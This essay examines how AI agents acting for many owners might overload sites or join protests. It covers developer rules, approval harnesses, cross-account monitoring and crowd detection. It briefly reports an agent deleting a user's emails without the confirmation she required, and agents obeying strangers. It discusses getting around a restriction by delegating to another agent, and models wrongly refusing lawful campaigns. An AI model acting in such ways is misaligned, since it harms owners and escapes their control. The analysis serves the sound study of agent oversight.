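Anthropic and OpenAI both have rules about whose instructions their models should follow. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to think and behave. Under it, Claude should treat instructions in an email or document that a user shares as information rather than simply carrying them out. OpenAI sets out its rules in its Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. OpenAI sets the outer limits, businesses that build on its models direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI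 Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged from the previous version. One addition is that a model should not get around a restriction by delegating. An agent barred from flooding a website therefore should not ask another agent to do it.

The agents in *Agents of Chaos* did most of what strangers asked, which shows why such a rule is needed. But a published rule describes what a company is aiming for, and OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

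An agent that obeyed its owner perfectly could still carry out a stranger's plan. If told to "help the campaign", it could treat the plan purely as information, conclude that it would help, and act on it. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, which leaves more room for this. Under the Spec, however, a model should not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

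A strict version of the rule would hinder organised groups. A union member might want an agent to follow the union's instructions during a strike without approving each one. Owners should be able to give that permission and say which acts it covers.

### Asking before joining

An agent could also ask for its owner's approval before joining others in an action. To be useful, the request has to include what the agent would do, who called for the action, roughly how many others are taking part and when it would end. Otherwise the owner is agreeing only to a cause, as the "hive mind" volunteers did in 2010.

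According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's Model Spec says a model should check with users when it expects they might not stand by a request after thinking it over. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the sender may regret. The model can point this out but should leave the choice to the user. A request to join a blockade seems at least as good a reason to check.

Requiring the owner's approval through the software around a model is safer than just telling the model to ask. Summer Yue had told her agent to ask first, but it deleted her emails without confirming. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls this software the harness. It turns the model's output into actions and can include approval checkpoints. If the harness will not send a form until the owner presses a button, the model cannot send it without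 approval by mistake, unless it has another way to send it.

The wait also slows the agents. If half the owners are at work or asleep and take more than three hours to answer, a website's staff have time to prepare.

The same delay would hurt a lawful campaign to stop a vote scheduled for that evening, and would exclude people who can't look at their phones at work. People who get too many approval requests also tend to accept them without reading them. A limited standing permission would help, such as "send the council up to two letters a month about rent, and show me each one afterwards".

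An agent should also say where its participant count comes from. "4,000 others have joined" is a strong reason for a hesitant owner to say yes, and those 4,000 could be fake participants.

### What if every agent did this?

Asking every owner for approval would not have protected the permit office, because each of the 5,000 could have approved one form that was harmless on its own. To recognize the problem, an agent has to consider what would happen if every agent that received the same request complied.

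People already reason this way. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020), Sydney Levine and colleagues gave participants a story about someone who wants to use a more effective fishing hook on a shared lake. Participants found this less acceptable when many others also wanted to use the hook, even if only one person was going to use it.

There is some evidence that the test improves the behaviour of AI agents. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had groups of five agents share resources such as a stock of fish. With most models, the agents soon exhausted them. The resources lasted significantly longer when the researchers prompted the agents to consider what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount. But the agents in each group met month after month and could talk to each other, which makes cooperation much easier than it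 would be among 5,000 agents acting for strangers.

In Claude's constitution, Anthropic suggests a related exercise, which is to imagine many different users sending the same message and choose the reply that would be best across all of them. This mainly helps with requests that a few of those users would misuse. The permit office case needs a further step, because every sender may be honest and the harm comes from the combined effect of their requests.

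The constitution also points out that copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so their choices are closely linked and their mistakes add up. The question is therefore less hypothetical for an agent than for a person, because if one copy agrees to file at nine, most other copies given the same request probably will too.

At the permit office, the agents should file at another time rather than refuse. If each agent picked one of six working days at random, the office would receive about 833 forms a day, typically varying by about 26, so more than 1,000 in a day would be extremely unlikely. The agents would not have to communicate, but each would need a real random number, because copies that only try to differ often make the same choice.

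The test can easily go wrong, because the result depends on how the agent describes the act. The same filing fails if described as "file a form at nine on Monday" but passes as "file a form this week". The test also gives a bad answer for boycotts. If every customer joined one, the company might go bankrupt, but customers have every right to shop elsewhere. An agent that refused to do anything that would cause damage if everyone did it could not book a seat on a popular train.

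A workable test would therefore have to ignore losses the target has no right to avoid, such as lost customers, and count others, such as a blocked emergency line. Many cases will fall in between. For example, a ministry is inconvenienced if its complaints page is slow for a morning, but perhaps a government should tolerate that.

OpenAI addresses the same problem with rules on side effects. According to Newsroom America, the Spec's idea of minimising harm includes considering foreseeable consequences. OpenAI has also expanded its guidance on controlling and communicating side effects, but Mowshowitz notes that it moved that guidance to a level that users can explicitly override. An owner might therefore be able to tell an agent to ignore the office's workload, unless another rule prevented it.

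### Anthropic's "many hands"

Claude's constitution deals more directly with joint action in a passage about the abuse of power. Anthropic observes that people who try to seize power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, and that they fail when enough refuse. AI could remove this check by doing the work of those people. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that such a seizure requires, and to refuse to help.

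Anthropic's constitution for Claude compares the model to a soldier who "might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters", a passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, published by the California Law Review. Under the constitution, Claude should likewise refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

This passage protects protesters more than it restricts them. It would apply if a government asked thousands of agents to identify people at a march, or to pose as citizens who support a ban on marches. Nothing in it counts against 5,000 residents who object to a parking charge.

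One weakness of the comparison with soldiers is that each soldier decides individually. If each of 10,000 soldiers independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing an unlawful order, about 500 will refuse. If 10,000 copies of a model all make the same judgement, with a 5 per cent chance of refusing, there is a 5 per cent chance that all of them refuse and a 95 per cent chance that none do. Real copies do not agree quite so perfectly, but if the model misjudges an order, nearly all of them could still wrongly refuse it or wrongly carry it out.

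### What a developer can see across accounts

A developer whose models serve thousands of owners can look for patterns across agents that would not be visible from any single one. Its software can summarise requests, group similar ones and raise an alert when a group suddenly grows, especially if the requests name the same website and time.

Anthropic described such a system, Clio, in December 2024. Clio uses a model to summarise conversations without identifying details, groups the summaries by subject, and hides groups that are too small. Anthropic reported that Clio had revealed a network of automated accounts producing text to manipulate search engines. The overall pattern broke the rules even though no individual conversation did. The company also used Clio to look for misuse before the 2024 American election.

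That is good evidence that a developer can catch a false crowd, but much weaker evidence that it can tell a lawful campaign from an attack, since both produce a sudden rise in similar requests from real customers. An alert that paused all those requests would stop a petition on the day it became popular.

The system also has to process everyone's requests, including their political opinions, which European data protection law treats as especially sensitive. Summaries and minimum group sizes protect people as long as the developer only wants to know what is happening. Once the developer decides to act against a group, somebody has to look up its members' accounts. A ministry might then try to obtain the resulting list of people who asked their agents to oppose it.

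Preventing an accidental overload requires far less information about users. A developer could count how many agents are about to send something to the same office, without recording whose agents they are or what they want to say, and delete the count the next day. If the total exceeded the office's limit, the software could send the submissions at different times. If people used agents from several developers, the developers would have to pool their counts, and whoever held the combined figures could see a movement forming.

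### What a website can see

A website can avoid some of these problems by stating its limits. Existing web standards let a server send a reply indicating that a program has made too many requests and when it can try again. An agent that follows this reply will spread out its visits without the site having to know who owns the agent.

Some sites will also want to know whether a crowd is hostile. In *SwarmReconGuard*, Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya (2026) tested whether a site can recognise visitors who each behave normally but together gather a lot of information about it. Hammond and colleagues had listed this kind of information gathering as one form a swarm attack could take. The experiment did not include protests or attempts to overload a site.

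The researchers built an imitation of a city's online service, with tickets, permits and a diagnostic page. In each run, between 10 and 10,000 simulated visitors, which followed scripts and were not AI agents, sent three requests each. Four kinds of crowd were harmless, including one that rushed to the most popular pages, and seven gathered information for an attacker. Each kind ran ten times at each of four sizes, for a total of 440 runs and 3,666,300 requests.

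The detectors saw only what a website would see, such as the requests, their timing and the replies. They took the requests in batches of up to 64 and measured, for example, how many different records the visitors asked for and how evenly they spread across the service. One detector compared how likely these measurements would be in an attack and in ordinary traffic. Another added up such comparisons over time:

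Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Λₜ),

where Λₜ is positive if batch t looks more like an attack than like ordinary traffic. Suspicious batches raise the total, ordinary ones lower it, and the alarm goes off when it passes a limit. The researchers set the limits using 299 separate runs of harmless traffic.

| Detector | Caught, kinds of attack used to build it | Caught, new kinds of attack | Harmless runs flagged |
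|---|---|---|---|
| Single comparison | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| Comparisons added up over time | 75% | 20.5% | 1.25% |
| Three signals combined and added up | 48.75% | 21.5% | 0.625% |

The 3 per cent figure matters most here, because a detector that looked perfect on familiar attacks missed nearly all the others. The combined detector did much better with the largest crowds, catching 60 of 70 attacks at 10,000 visitors and flagging none of the harmless runs.

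The low false-alarm rates are uncertain because the test included only 160 harmless runs. A detector that flagged none of them could still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 2 per cent. For the 40 harmless runs at the largest size, the rate could be as high as 7 per cent. The detectors also did not block anyone, so the test does not show what happens to visitors whom a site wrongly turns away.

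Tavakkoli and colleagues also state a limit that no better detector could overcome. If hostile and innocent crowds are equally common, the best possible accuracy is

½(1 + D),

where D measures how much the two kinds of traffic differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct. At the permit office, the 50 residents who wanted a failure sent the same form as everyone else, so D is 0 and the office might as well toss a coin.

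### Why most flags could be wrong

Hostile and innocent crowds are not equally common, and this matters more than the quality of the detector. Suppose 1 surge of visitors in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 2 per cent of innocent surges. Out of 100,000 surges, 100 are attacks and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 innocent ones. The share of flags that are right is

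95 / (95 + 1,998) ≈ 4.5%,

or about 1 in 22.

For half its flags to be right, the detector could flag only about 1 innocent surge in 1,050. To show that it was this accurate, researchers would need to test it on more than 3,000 innocent surges without a false alarm. If a second test had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, about 69 per cent of the surges flagged by both would be attacks. However, requiring both flags would catch only 90 per cent of attacks.

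At a ticket site, attacks may be much more common because resellers use automated buyers. If 1 surge in 10 were an attack, the same detector would be right 84 per cent of the time. Even so, a fan whom the site wrongly blocks loses a seat for good, while a queue that treats everyone alike only makes that fan wait.

A surge before a public deadline is normal, because many people leave their forms until the last day. If the office rejects a flagged form just before the deadline, its sender may lose the right to object. It would be better to accept every form, record when it arrived and examine suspicious ones later. If the system cannot handle the volume, the office can extend the deadline.

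Protests are likely to produce more than their share of false alarms, because participants often act at the same time, use the same words and visit a page that few people normally read. Suppose 500 of the 100,000 surges are protests and the detector flags half of them. Its overall false-alarm rate could still be 2 per cent, but it would flag 250 protests and 95 attacks. A flag would be a fair reason to slow the traffic for a few minutes, but a very poor one to close accounts or call the police.

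### Who decides which causes an agent may join

Developers already decide when an agent should refuse, through the rules they write and the way they train their models. If a few companies supply most agents, they could stop a protest without intending to. In Granovetter's original crowd of 100, each person joins only if everyone before them has. If 40 per cent of the crowd use a model that declines to take part, on average only one or two people will join before the first refusal ends the chain. Owners can still act for themselves, but without the agent they need more time and skill.

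Developers may want their agents to refuse requests for reasons that have little to do with harm to others. OpenAI (2025) listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among the goals of an earlier Spec. A boycott of a large customer, or of the developer itself, would test how much weight that goal has. Under a good rule in Anthropic's constitution, Claude should give the company's interests no special weight, and should help with a request that would harm Anthropic if it would normally help with similar requests.

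OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it does not want control of AI "concentrated in the hands of a few". It has also argued against letting a model choose which instructions to follow based on its own view of what is good for society. This is a strong argument for letting owners choose which causes their agents support, but a weaker one for letting them choose the methods, because an owner's freedom to support a cause does not include a right to take down a hospital's website.

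Governments could decide instead, and democratic laws have more authority than a company's rules. But a government that wanted to end a protest would then only need to give orders to a few companies, rather than arrest thousands of people.

Public consultation has been fairly modest so far. OpenAI ran pilot studies for an earlier Spec in which about 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules, and Constantin reports that it is asking the public where they disagree with the new one. The company still makes the final decision. A Lawfare article makes a similar criticism of Anthropic, arguing that a constitution normally limits a ruler's power to protect the ruled and that Anthropic did not write its document for that purpose. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes the document as a training tool that neither binds Anthropic nor makes it legally liable.

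The fairest arrangement would be for owners to choose the cause, the law to set the outer limits, and developers to refuse only harmful methods, whatever the cause. Outsiders could check whether developers favor one side by sending a model pairs of requests that differ only in which side they support, such as letters for and against a new road, and comparing how often it refuses each side. Developers should also make sure that an agent tells its owner when it has declined a request, so that the owner can still write the letter personally before the deadline.

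### Models that people run themselves

Someone who runs an open model at home can change its instructions, retrain it to refuse less and remove the approval step from the harness. No developer sees the requests, so nobody can count them across accounts. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* describes a dispute over whether such models make a developer's rules irrelevant.

They do not, at least for accidents, because most people don't want to overwhelm a permit office and many will keep their software's default settings. Suppose 4,500 of the 5,000 agents each pick one of ten working days at random, while the other 500 all file on the first morning. The office would receive about 950 forms that day and would normally cope. OpenClaw's maintainers could therefore prevent many accidents by making agents spread out their filings by default, even though any owner could switch this off.

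Deliberate attacks are different, because a few determined people can carry them out even if everyone else holds back. Reid and colleagues conclude that once agents interact on the open internet, the available controls depend increasingly on shared frameworks and public infrastructure that no single organisation controls. They did not directly analyse interactions between private individuals' agents, which would make up most of a leaderless movement.

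The website's own defences still work against these agents. A queue, spare capacity or a paper form at the counter helps regardless of which model an agent runs on. The city has to pay for these measures, and a small city may be able to afford only the paper form.
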